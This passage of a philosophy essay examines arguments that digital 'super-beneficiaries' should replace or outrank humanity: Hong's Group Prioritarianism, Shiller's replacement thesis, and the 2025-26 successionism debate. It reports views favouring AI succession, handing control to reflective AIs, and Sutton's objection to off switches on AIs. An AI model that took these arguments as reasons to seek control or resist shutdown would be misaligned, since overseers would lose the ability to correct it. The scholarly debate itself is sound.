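Under a weaker principle, modelled on weak person-affecting views, the oppression could be wrong because it lowers total welfare. But the super-beneficiaries' enormous total welfare could then also make up for the loss of humanity. Hong chooses the strong principle to rule this out.

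In his 2023 draft, FSH argued that the strong principle is easier to accept than its person-affecting counterpart. Suppose that a new species of insect will evolve if we exploit the environment for our own benefit, but a new species of bird with better lives will evolve if we conserve it. He sees no reason to give up our present welfare so that the birds exist instead of the insects. This is fairly persuasive about insects and birds, perhaps because we are used to thinking that no particular species had to evolve. It is less persuasive if one of the new groups would be miserable, since the principle gives no reason to prefer a happy group to a miserable one.

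The strong principle also blocks a second version of the replacement argument, in which every ten super-beneficiaries form a new group. With the square root function, one such group adds 31.6, more than three times what all 100 humans add together, but under the strong principle each replacement is incomparable with what came before. Hong thinks this version is moot because putting each newcomer in a new group would require us to treat every group completely differently in society. That seems too hasty for digital minds, since engineers could build them to many designs with very different capacities for welfare, and Hong uses such differences to distinguish humans from super-beneficiaries.

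### The welfare of past humans

The strong principle seems to undo the result that Hong wanted. A world with only super-beneficiaries contains different groups from a world they share with humans, so the two should be incomparable. Hong answers in a footnote that nobody can now create a world in which humans never existed. We can choose among three futures:

1. Only humans exist.
2. Humans and super-beneficiaries exist together.
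3. Super-beneficiaries exist and humans die out.

All three histories contain humans, but only the second and third also contain super-beneficiaries. Because those two contain the same groups, Group Prioritarianism can rank them against each other, but it cannot compare either with the first. Hong concludes that once super-beneficiaries exist, letting humanity die out would make the world worse. A person-affecting view would not give humanity this protection then.

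On this theory, replacement by super-beneficiaries is worse than sharing the future with them, but it remains incomparable with a future that has no super-beneficiaries.

The footnote also creates a difficulty that Hong does not discuss. If past humans belong to the group, their welfare presumably counts toward its total. Let that past welfare be *H*, on the scale on which the remaining resources could give future humans 100 units. On the square root, the value of a future is √(*H* + *x*) + √(1,000*y*), and the best share for future humans is no longer 100/1,001 percent but

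(100 − 1,000*H*)/1,001 percent.

The share falls to zero at *H* = 0.1. If the 100 humans of the running example follow 100 earlier humans like themselves, *H* is 100, so the square-root version would give every remaining resource to the super-beneficiaries. The logarithm would do the same, since it makes the share (100 − *H*)/2 percent. With *r* = 2, future humans would still get 94%.

In practice, the result depends on how long the future is. Under the square root, no future humans should exist if past welfare exceeds a thousandth of the welfare that the remaining resources could provide for humans. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. If their lives were roughly as good as future ones, the remaining resources would have to sustain more than 10¹⁴ people before any future humans should exist. A thousand generations of ten billion people, or 10¹³ in total, would be too few. If the future could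 contain 10¹⁷ people, past welfare would hardly matter.

Hong considers how history affects the theory when he replies to a version of the Egyptology objection. In the example, Asim is Egyptian, Brandon is not, and they are equally well off. If ancient Egypt had a golden age, the theory implies that it is better to give a chocolate bar to Brandon than to Asim, so one must study Egyptology to know who should get it. Hong finds this less troubling than the Egyptology objection to averageism because neither gift would make things worse, and neither would the continued existence of either group. He also considers sensitivity to history an advantage, since reparations are meant to compensate for past wrongs.

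Hong's first reply is correct when the extra lives take no resources from others. When resources are limited, humans can continue only if super-beneficiaries get less, and then a good human past can make it better for there to be no more humans. Hong could leave past welfare out of the total and still count humanity as a group that exists in every future. But he would then lose his explanation of the reparations case, which depends on counting past welfare.

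### Which groups count

The discussion so far assumes exactly two groups. Hong points out that the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and totalism if everyone belongs to a single group. Between these limits, the number of groups matters as much as the choice of *g*.

If humans form *m* groups and super-beneficiaries form one, the square-root share for humans is *m*/(*m* + 1,000). A thousand human groups, perhaps one for each of a thousand languages, would therefore get half the resources. If super-beneficiaries also came in a thousand groups, the human share would fall back to 0.1%. The even split under the logarithm depends just as much on how groups are counted, because the logarithm gives every group the same share. Humans, counted as one group, would get a third if mice also counted as a group, and a millionth if there were a million groups.

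Hong suggests that relevant groups are those whose defining features help to explain vast differences in welfare. Race and gender qualify where they do this, but the number of hairs on someone's head does not. The difference between humans and super-beneficiaries qualifies easily. He adds that a group can count without meeting this test. Cantonese speakers in China, for example, may count as a distinct minority even if they are as well off as everyone else.

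The test also lets in some groups that it shouldn't. For example, the group of everyone with exactly Bob's level of welfare passes, because its members share a feature that explains why they are not at some other level. Hong calls such groups gerrymandered and thinks we can exclude them by asking whether a transfer to people at Bob's level would make things better just because they are at that level, which it would not.

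He defends this procedure by comparing it with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. According to Lewis, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. We have to use our judgements about counterfactuals to learn which similarities matter. Suppose the president had pressed the nuclear button during the Korean War. A world in which the button malfunctioned might be most like ours overall, since it has no nuclear explosion, but we don't conclude that the button would have malfunctioned. Likewise, Hong thinks we learn which groups matter from our judgements about distribution. FSH, in the draft, went further and doubted that any set of principles would pick out the right groups.

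The comparison shows that a theory can be informative before anyone has defined its central term. But leaving the term undefined makes the theory less useful in an argument about replacement. People agree on many counterfactuals, and these can settle what similarity means before a disputed one comes up. They agree much less about how to divide resources between humans and digital minds. Someone who thinks digital minds are simply more people may put everyone in one group, and Hong's method gives them little reason not to.

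Some relationships that seem morally important can't define the separate groups required, because, as Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) observe in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, such relationships are generally not transitive. You may have such a relationship with your grandmother, and she with hers, and so on back to ancient Egypt, although you have none with an ancient Egyptian. Species or hardware would define clearer groups, but a human who gradually replaces parts of her brain with electronics would be hard to place.

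### The Few and the Masses

A group can have low total welfare because its members are badly off or because it has few members. Hong illustrates the problem with a case he calls Neglect the Masses. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more royal with a merely okay life. If the Masses are numerous enough, their total welfare exceeds that of the Few, and Hong says that with a sufficiently concave *g*, it is then better to create the royal.

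Neither of his own functions is "sufficiently concave" to give the bad result. With the logarithm, doubling a group's welfare always adds the same amount, about 0.69, and the new royal could match this only by doubling the welfare of the Few. With the square root, doubling the welfare of the Masses adds more the larger they are. The bad result requires *r* to be above 1. With *r* = 2 and ten royals at welfare 100, adding a royal at 1 is better than doubling the welfare of the Masses once there are about fifty million of them at 0.01 each. But humans get more than half of the resources in competition with super-beneficiaries only if *r* is above 1, so every version in this family that gives them the larger share also has the bad result.

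A milder form of the problem affects every version. If the Masses have a hundred times the total welfare of the Few, then under the square-root version a small gain to a royal counts ten times as much as the same gain to one of the Masses. The theory can even favour hiring the privileged candidate in the job case. Suppose the marginalised group has ten million members at welfare 5 and the privileged group has one million at 20. The marginalised group has the larger total, so a gain to one of its members counts for less.

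The first of Hong's two replies is to measure each group's welfare with a variable-value view, on which extra members add less and less. This would remove much of the advantage of size and also help humanity. If we apply the variable-value function with an upper limit of 100 to each group separately and use the square root as *g*, the best population in Hong's sequence has 53 humans and 470 super-beneficiaries. If we add the two groups' scores without applying *g*, the best population still has 28 humans. In both cases, the last few hundred super-beneficiaries add almost nothing. Humans lose this protection if the upper limit is ten billion.

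His second reply accepts the verdict. Humans are the Few compared with insects, so a theory that always favours the Masses might give all our resources to insects. We are the Masses compared with super-beneficiaries, who might get everything under a theory that always favours the Few. Hong describes his theory as a reasonable middle ground between the two. The reply describes humanity's position well, but it supports the theory only for someone who already wants humans to keep a share of the resources. It also gives the marginalised candidate no reason to accept a rule that favours a small and privileged group.

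### Adding up group averages

One could remove the effect of group size altogether by adding up the average welfare of each group. Grill holds a view of this kind, in which people are grouped by year of birth. He thinks that future lives may have value only collectively, so that it matters how well each generation lives but not whether it includes one more unexceptional person.

If the groups are humans and super-beneficiaries instead, every mixed world in Hong's sequence scores 1 + 100 = 101, and a world of only super-beneficiaries scores 100. Once there are some super-beneficiaries, replacing more humans therefore makes no difference until the last one, whose replacement makes things worse.

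The view can also rank a world highly because it contains many kinds of being, even if each kind has very little welfare. For example, 101 kinds, each with one small, efficient member at welfare 0.01, would have averages that sum to 1.01. They would outrank a world of 100 humans, yet all of them together would need only about a tenth of the resources that sustain one human. This resembles a problem that Grill accepts for his version, on which five billion years of lives at level 1 are as good as five million years of lives at level 1,000. He suggests that anyone troubled by this could give extra weight to high averages, which is the opposite of Hong's priority for the group that has less.

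Tarsney and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They compare two outcomes for the same three people:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| First period | One person at 21, one at 31 (average 26) | One person at 30 |
| Second period | One person at 11 | One person at 10, one at 20 (average 15) |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

In outcome B, the middle person is born later and everyone is worse off by 1. But she was below average in the first period and is above average in the second, so moving her raises both averages. The sum of averages therefore implies that B is better, although it is worse for everyone. Tarsney and colleagues argue that this can happen with any view that sums group averages and lies between averageism and totalism, provided the same person could belong to different groups.

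They also doubt that being born in the same year makes one life relevant to the value of another. On Grill's view, a couple might have reason to delay having a child until a year when no periodical cicadas hatch, so that their child belongs to a smaller group and raises its average more. Grouping by species would avoid this absurdity, but not the problem of people who change groups.

### Group membership and welfarism

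Hong's theory uses totals, not averages, so the result by Tarsney and colleagues does not apply to it directly, but moving someone between groups causes a similar problem. If each group counts for the square root of its total welfare, a population of 1,000 super-beneficiaries at welfare 100 and one human at welfare 1 scores 317.2, while a population of 1,001 super-beneficiaries at welfare 100 scores 316.4. The populations are the same size, and the only difference in welfare is that the second has a life at 100 in place of the human's life at 1. Anonymity and the Pareto principle together therefore imply that the second is better.

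Hong could reply that the second population contains no humans, so the strong principle makes the two incomparable. But if one human with welfare 1 is added to each population, both contain the same groups, and the first still scores higher, at 317.6 against 317.4. Now suppose one of the two humans in the first population could become a super-beneficiary while remaining the same person, perhaps by having her brain scanned. If this raised her lifetime welfare from 1 to 100 and affected nobody else, the world would still get worse according to the theory.

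It can also violate Egalitarian Dominance by ranking one outcome above another that is better for everyone. If 1,001 super-beneficiaries and one human all have welfare 100, the score is 326.4. If one of the super-beneficiaries had instead lived as a human, with both humans at 60 and the remaining 1,000 super-beneficiaries at 99.9, the score would be 327.0.

Whether such a theory is welfarist depends on the definition of welfarism. Hong says his theory is welfarist because it treats only well-being as valuable. Group membership affects how much a unit of welfare counts but has no value of its own, and a world without welfare is no better for having many groups. His claim is at least defensible on the broad definition that only welfare makes outcomes better or worse.

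Many theorists would also want the value of a population to depend only on the welfare levels in it. Hong's theory does not meet this condition. Suppose that 100 individuals all have welfare 1. The square-root score is about 10.9 if 99 are human and one is digital, but 14.1 if 50 are human and 50 are digital, even though the welfare levels are the same in both cases.

Hong might answer that groups have welfare too, and that each group's welfare differs between the two populations. Tarsney and colleagues reject the corresponding claim about birth cohorts. They allow that clubs or corporations might have features that give them moral importance of their own, but deny that a mere collection of individuals born in the same period does. Humanity is arguably more than a mere collection, since it has a shared history and some common institutions, which a stock of super-beneficiaries running on separate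 computers might lack.

Group Prioritarianism is at least impartial between groups, unlike a rule that simply puts humans first. It applies the same function to each group, so it would protect super-beneficiaries if humans were the more efficient kind. *Eigenism* develops an alternative that weights each individual's welfare by how connected they are to the agent, which could favour humans if we are more closely connected to one another than to machines. But a super-beneficiary could use the same method to favour its own kind, and would then disagree with humans about which future is better. Group Prioritarianism gives the same ranking to everyone who agrees on what the groups are.

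## From a better world to what we should do

The claim that a world of super-beneficiaries would be better does not imply that we should bring that world about unless we add a premise connecting value with action. Maximising consequentialism supplies a very strong premise, that we must always produce the best outcome we can. O'Brien's normative problem for totalism needs only a weak one, that we have some reason to make the world better, though other reasons may outweigh it.

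Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who saw nothing wrong with celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A totalist like Sidgwick would object to the lost happiness. But if super-beneficiaries replaced the missing children, total happiness would rise, and the same reasoning would make refusing to have children close to a duty.

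### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humans should arrange their own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that leaving out our defects, from ageing to cruelty, will be comparatively easy. He starts from a principle that most people already accept when they think about climate change, and does not assume totalism or any other axiology.

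1. Future Nonmaleficence: we should not improve our own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who will exist.
2. No good reason supports accepting this principle while rejecting its counterpart about benefits.
3. So we should accept Future Beneficence: when a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if it changes who those generations are.
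4. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could turn the land, energy and effort that sustain humans into much better lives.
5. A gradual succession need not cost the people now alive very much.
6. Hence the Artificial Replacement Thesis: once we can design beings whose lives are significantly better than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our extinction and devote the resources to them.

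The thesis requires better lives as well as greater efficiency, so it covers super-beneficiaries but not small efficient beings such as mice. Replacing humans with small efficient beings would need a different argument.

Shiller rules out forcing extinction on people who don't want it, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Each generation of humans could be much smaller than the one before, and the last would have its artificial descendants for company. He also leaves open how strong the "should" is. A right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to keep having children, and those who do may do nothing wrong. He claims that letting artificial beings replace us would be the decent thing for us to do as a species.

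Shiller compares this with Julian Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence, under which parents should select the child with the best expected life from those they could have. It seems morally irrelevant to Shiller that the best candidate is made of silicon. He prefers his own principle mainly because it also includes the benefits to every generation after the next. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth for the same purpose.

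### From not harming to benefiting

Accepting nonmaleficence gives us some reason to accept beneficence too. Suppose that we can have 10 units of well-being while future people have 50, or 9 while future people have 100. If we are heading for the second outcome, then under Future Nonmaleficence we must not switch to the first. If we are heading for the first, then under Future Beneficence we should switch to the second. Only the starting point differs between the two cases, so anyone who accepts one principle and rejects the other has to explain why the starting point matters.

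One explanation is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Shiller finds this distinction highly suspect, and suggests that it borrows its appeal from the difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it, which neither principle mentions. It also fits this case badly. Continuing the human species takes billions of acts of having and raising children, while childless extinction takes only omissions. (Building the successors is an act, but not one that harms them.)

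Another explanation is that it is wrong to divert history from its present course towards less well-being, but not obligatory to divert it towards more. Shiller answers that this makes sense only if history has a course independent of our decisions. When the future depends on whether we choose human or artificial descendants, it is hard to say which outcome is the default.

He does not consider a third possibility, that we wrong future people only if we leave them below some decent minimum. Someone who holds this view can object to climate change because it may leave many people below the minimum, and still deny that we owe anyone the best possible successors. Humans with happy lives are above the minimum. But this view gives no reason to conserve resources when later generations will be well off either way. In Hong's version of the non-identity problem, we choose between future people with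 a welfare level of 100 and different people with a level of 50. Many of us think we should conserve even if 50 is above the minimum. Anyone who thinks so *because* the people at 100 are better off has accepted most of what Shiller's argument requires.

His other argument is less successful. Almost every policy will both harm and benefit people in the distant future. If only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything, so the benefits must count too. But they might count only by offsetting harms. Jeff McMahan distinguishes between benefits that give us a reason to act and benefits that merely cancel reasons against acting. A policy that harms future people by 10 units and benefits them by 30 could be permissible because the benefit cancels the harm, even if nobody has a duty to pursue such a benefit for its own sake. This would make policymaking possible without giving us a duty to replace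 ourselves.

### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

Shiller replies to three objections. One is that human imperfections give our lives depth, since there is little achievement in overcoming obstacles that could never have defeated us. He accepts this, but points out that we can build obstacles into artificial lives as well. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the best amount of misery, and nobody teaches their children to manage money badly so that becoming solvent later will mean more. Even if limits we choose for ourselves are worth less than limits the world imposes, the artificial beings would not have chosen theirs.

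A more practical objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects designing new minds to be easier than repairing old ones, which is a guess about technology. His better point is that even a perfected human body would need food and space, but this applies only to humans who remain biological. People who survived the transfer of their minds to computers would escape most of these needs, so his only remaining objection to that route is that it may be harder. Those people would also be our descendants in more than a figurative sense.

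The diversity objection holds that humans make the world more varied, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller grants that something of value would disappear if identical artificial beings used up all the Earth's resources, however good their lives were. This concession goes beyond welfarism, because identical happy lives contain as much welfare as varied ones. But he denies that the value of diversity supports keeping many humans, because designers could get more variety than nature does from the same resources, and humans have destroyed much natural variety. He adds that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety, and that a small community of humans would preserve the species.

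A simple model supports most of this. Suppose that a world's value is its total welfare plus a fixed bonus for each kind of being in it. Keeping one human instead of ten super-beneficiaries reduces total welfare by 999 units, so the bonus must exceed 999 to justify keeping her. It never justifies keeping a second human, because she adds no new kind. A being of some novel kind that needs as few resources as our small efficient beings would add the same bonus while reducing total welfare by only about 1 unit. Someone who thinks that humanity is worth more than a thousand such novel beings probably values its particular history rather than diversity.

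The appeal to fairness is weaker. A happy human child born among super-beneficiaries could not have been born as one of them instead, and Shiller himself holds that people with lives worth living benefit from the choices that led to their existence.

### What a ban on killing adds

In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers argued about replacement on a smaller scale, in connection with eating animals. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer asked whether it is wrong to kill a happy animal painlessly if an equally happy one takes its place. He concluded that beings with no sense of their own future might be replaceable, but that persons are not, because killing them thwarts their desire to go on living.

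In his review of the book, H. L. A. Hart objected that Singer's theory doesn't support this exception. Singer wanted to satisfy preferences as far as possible, and he allowed other people's preferences to outweigh someone's desire to live. Hart saw no reason why new preferences created to replace that desire could not outweigh it too. Dale Jamieson raised a similar problem in 1983.

Singer later suggested that we might treat a preference as a debt. Creating one opens a debit, and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero, so creating and satisfying new preferences can't make up for thwarting someone's desire to live. This view blocks replacement, but it also implies that a super-beneficiary whose every wish came true would add nothing to the world, and that a child with a single frustrated wish would make it worse. The best policy would be to create nobody, which is roughly what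 negative utilitarianism also implies.

A constraint against killing blocks the conclusion that we should replace humans, and it requires less revision. It says that certain acts are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes, so someone can accept it together with totalism's ranking. They have to give up consequentialism, but they can keep welfarism about value and don't have to change any of the theories considered so far. The usual worry is that the gains from replacement could override the constraint. Many people who believe in constraints think that enormous stakes can override them, and a gain of 1,000 for each loss of 1, repeated billions of times, may be enormous enough.

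Even an absolute constraint against killing protects only people who could be killed, so it doesn't rule out Shiller's gradual succession. Neither does contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Torres cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on people alive now. Torres also notes that a birth rate that stays below replacement is enough to cause extinction, even if some people keep having children.

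### Permission to decline

Many moral theories include options as well as constraints. An option permits people not to do what would be best when doing it would require too great a sacrifice. A couple who want a child could appeal to an option to decline Shiller's proposal. His own principle allows for this, because it applies only where the sacrifice for us is comparatively small. He thinks a comfortable succession would meet this condition, but childlessness is a considerable sacrifice for people who badly want children.

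Options are therefore a good answer to a supposed duty to step aside, but they give no objection to stepping aside by choice, because a person who has an option may waive it. If most people came to prefer artificial children, options would give no grounds for objecting to the result.

Options also protect humans less once digital minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom observe that many non-utilitarian views let us keep our own possessions and forbid us to redistribute other people's, but that quite ordinary principles would still transfer a great deal to digital minds. In their basic income example, a fund of 200 units supports 100 humans, who each need 1 unit to live, and super-beneficiaries, who each need 0.1, become entitled to equal shares. Once there are more than 100 super-beneficiaries, a share is less than a human needs. They could keep multiplying until there were 1,900 of them, each with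 just enough to live. Paying unequal stipends so as to benefit everyone equally would not help, since the same money buys a digital mind far more life. Humans would need either privileges over beings of equal moral status or limits on how fast those beings may reproduce.

Agar's reason not to create such beings rests on this sort of prospect. Of all the ways to accept the ranking and reject the duty, his departs least from welfarism, because he needs to count only how badly humans would fare. However, he needs to count it from a human point of view. From an impartial one, super-beneficiaries would have stronger claims than ours just because of how much good their lives would contain, which was the case for creating them. Shulman and Bostrom note that people who value the creation of good lives would regard a failure to create these as a catastrophe in its own right. Settling in advance what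 the newcomers could claim might also avoid the conflict, and Agar's reason would then lose much of its force.

### Taking humanity's side

Perhaps humans need no impartial justification for preferring humans. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), Bernard Williams imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought the right question to ask a human convinced by their argument would be "Which side are you on?" He denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which to assess the importance of humans. Our concerns are human concerns, and we regularly treat the fact that someone is a fellow human as a reason to act.

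This preference differs from a constraint because it covers future humans as well as present ones. It can also leave the ranking of worlds unchanged. A mother can want her child to win a scholarship without believing that the world would be better than if a stranger's child won. Similarly, a human can hope for human descendants without believing that they would be better than the alternative. But if we build the preference into the ranking, by counting human welfare for more than equal welfare in other beings, the theory violates anonymity.

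The obvious reply is that people have said the same about race. Williams thought the cases different because racists rarely appeal to skin colour alone and usually offer other reasons, which turn out to be false. Shulman and Bostrom are more worried by the comparison. They advise anyone tempted by this position to look at what similar positions once justified, and they ask what entitles us to favour our own. If it is shared community, then "our own" will include digital minds who work with us as advisers, administrators and assistants, and may exclude humans on the other side of the world. If it is species membership alone, then only biology connects me with a human of the thirtieth century, and that seems a weak reason for loyalty.

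Parents may save their own child before two strangers, but hardly before a thousand, which is roughly the ratio at stake here. However, nobody dies if we fail to create super-beneficiaries, and justifying a preference for humans over possible beings presumably requires weaker partiality than justifying letting strangers drown. I find it hard to say how much weaker.

### Keeping what already exists

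Conservatives about value think that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). Someone who cares about a particular painting would not let it be destroyed just to get a slightly better one. Someone who would accept the exchange cares only about the amount of value, not about the thing that has it. Samuel Scheffler similarly argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, and that much of what we do would seem pointless to us if we knew that nobody would come after us.

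Cohen did not think that we should preserve existing things no matter how much better their replacements would be. A conservative could consistently accept a replacement that is 1,000 times better. It is also unclear what a conservative should want to preserve. Every human now alive will die whatever we do, so the thing to preserve must be humanity as a whole, and a humanity of a million people is still humanity. Conservatism is therefore better at explaining why the last human community would matter so much than at explaining why there should be ten billion of us.

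Scheffler's concern about pointlessness may not apply if someone comes after us. Artificial successors could continue our science and read our novels, and perhaps even care about them. Much the same goes for two other arguments against extinction that Torres describes: that we would leave great projects unfinished, and, from Hans Jonas, that without us there might be no beings who can take responsibility for what they do. Super-beneficiaries could finish the projects and take the responsibility. Shiller adds that our attachment to humanity resembles attachments that have made people unfair, such as those to sex or race. But a parent's attachment to a child is of the same general kind, and few people want to get rid of it.

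In "Conservatisms about the Valuable", Jacob Nebel distinguishes several explanations of the conservative intuition and prefers an "object-affecting" one. It is modelled on person-affecting views, and on it what matters is how our choices affect the valuable objects themselves. Destroying a painting is bad for that painting, whereas never making its replacement would not have been bad for the replacement. The explanation is neat, but it has the same difficulties as person-affecting views, including that new objects have the same standing as the old ones as soon as they exist.

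Conservatism is usually incompatible with welfarism. It can apply to a painting, which has no welfare, and if humanity matters as a historical object in addition to the lives of its members, then welfare is not all that matters. Conservatives can avoid saying that the world is worse without humanity by claiming only that we have reasons to preserve it. But those reasons would still be based on a value other than welfare.

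### A ten-thousandth for humanity

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A totalist regards C as about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so rich that a very small share would be more than humans have ever had.

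C is a settlement between people with different theories of value, whereas the shares in Hong's formula follow from one such theory. If each side had an even chance of getting everything without a settlement, each would expect about half of what it wants. Under C, both get at least 90%. Holding out would be better for a totalist only if their chance of getting everything were above about 99.99%, and for a defender of humanity only if theirs were above 90%.

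All this depends on total resources growing. If they stayed at the level that now sustains ten billion people, 0.01% would support a million. That exceeds the estimates Torres mentions for the smallest self-sustaining population, which range from 150 to 40,000, but it would clearly not be 90% as good as having everything. Keeping ten billion people at their present standard of living on 0.01% would require total resources to grow by a factor of 10,000. If the value of resources to humans follows the curve *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is a multiple of what humanity has today, C reaches 90% once the factor is 90,000. Such growth would be large for a single planet but small relative to the resources of a galaxy.

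*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a guest commentary attacking utilitarian influence in AI companies, says this arrangement would leave humans a terrarium while AIs get the cosmos. Its more serious objection is that nobody can control the outcome so exactly, and that a utilitarian who had to choose between human survival and a nearly maximal sum of welfare would choose the welfare. That seems right about a utilitarian who is certain of the theory, because the human share is worth only a ten-thousandth of the total to them, but it is much less clear for anyone who has doubts.

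Shulman and Bostrom also regard stability as the greater difficulty, because humans would have to keep their share for as long as they lived among more numerous and more capable minds. One solution would be to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. To test whether this is fair, they ask whether we would accept the same rules for beings like ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, we would surely restrict the practice, so limits on digital reproduction need not be discriminatory. They also point out that societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. It is harder to say whether we may design minds to consent to such an arrangement. Doing this to children would look sinister, although parents and schools regularly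 do something milder.

### Deciding without knowing which theory is true

Someone who is unsure whether totalism is true has their own reason to prefer C. Suppose they divide their confidence between totalism and a human-centred view that counts only how well humans fare. On the human-centred view, let A score 100, C 90 and B 0. On totalism, A scores 100 and B scores 100,000, as in the running example, and C scores about 99,990. If we treat the units as comparable, we can weight each score by their confidence in the theory behind it.

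| Policy | Totalism | Human-centred view | Expected score, 10% confidence in totalism | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B: all to super-beneficiaries | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 95,000 |
| C: 0.01% to humans | 99,990 | 90 | 10,080 | 50,040 | 94,995 |

C is best for any confidence in totalism between about 0.01% and 90%. This result assumes that the two theories' units are comparable, which is a large assumption because the theories differ on what matters and there is no obvious way to convert between their units. We could instead rescale each theory so that its best and worst policies are equally far apart. C is then best between about 9% and 99.99%. It does well on either scale because each theory rates it only slightly below the best policy.

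If C is unavailable, the choice between A and B depends almost entirely on how we scale the theories' values against each other. With comparable units, B beats A as soon as confidence in totalism exceeds 0.1%, because far more is at stake under totalism. With equalised scales, that confidence has to exceed 50%. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty imply we should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if we think this is probably a mistake. They find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans even if we think it probably isn't the best use of the resources.

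Another method gives each theory seats in an imaginary parliament and lets the delegates bargain. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, imagines one with 50% totalists, 30% holders of a person-affecting view and 20% critical-level theorists. The critical-level theorists would be harder to satisfy than delegates who favour humanity. They would count a totalist's ideal future as worse than nothing if it were full of lives below their critical level, as it might be, whereas a totalist might think the critical-level theorists' ideal future about 1% as good as it could be. Super-beneficiaries would suit both totalists and critical-level theorists if the critical level is below 100, but small efficient beings would not suit both.

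### The public argument in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the view that AI should succeed humanity was known as successionism, and its supporters had begun to hold meetings. Sigal Samuel attended one in New York that September and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness. He thought that if AI could carry the flame further, with kinds of bliss and value we cannot imagine, we should let it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same audience that AI should remain a tool.

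Few of the supporters' arguments are welfarist in the sense used here. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, whom critics often cite, said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that our understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called this playing dice with humanity's future. In a Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children, whom nobody would want to fit with an off switch, and said that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. These remarks express a suspicion of control and a belief in the worth of intelligence and consciousness, but none of them mentions total welfare.

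AI Frontiers considers utilitarians more dangerous than people who think like this, because compassion makes their view more persuasive. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's personal guess that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and 5% because AI will be fitter to survive. The essay is a little unfair to some of the people it names. It accurately quotes Shulman and Bostrom on how much welfare digital minds could produce and mentions the compromise, but it omits their warning that a naive way of respecting such minds could be disastrous for humanity.

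It likewise names Matthew Adelstein as someone who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". The essay by Bentham's Bulldog does argue for this, saying that such AIs would make wiser decisions than we do. But it says there should first be strong evidence that they are aligned, as well as tests on lower-stakes decisions. It also suggests that humans could keep the resources near them while AIs directed the rest of space. Humans could survive handing over decisions, but they would depend on what the AIs decided was right.

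Samuel's own objection is close to Williams's. She asks to whom a more valuable species would be valuable, and answers that value is always value to someone and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a fair reply to people who appeal to the point of view of the universe. But a welfarist can agree with it, since the lives of super-beneficiaries would be valuable to *them*. Samuel doesn't want humanity to stay exactly as it is either, and calls for a new humanism that we could use to decide which changes to welcome.

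Torres (October 2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionism" hides how widespread the underlying attitude is. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species, so long as these posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Sam Altman's statements show how someone can hold both views. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes him as wanting to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them", but it also quotes his 2017 post saying that we would either fade into an evolutionary side branch or work out how to merge with machines.

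A month later, the debate had moved from extinction to control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reported that many people she met in San Francisco regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She objected that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. One employee of an AI laboratory told her that losing self-determination was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. A welfarist can count that loss as bad only to the extent that it makes somebody's life worse.
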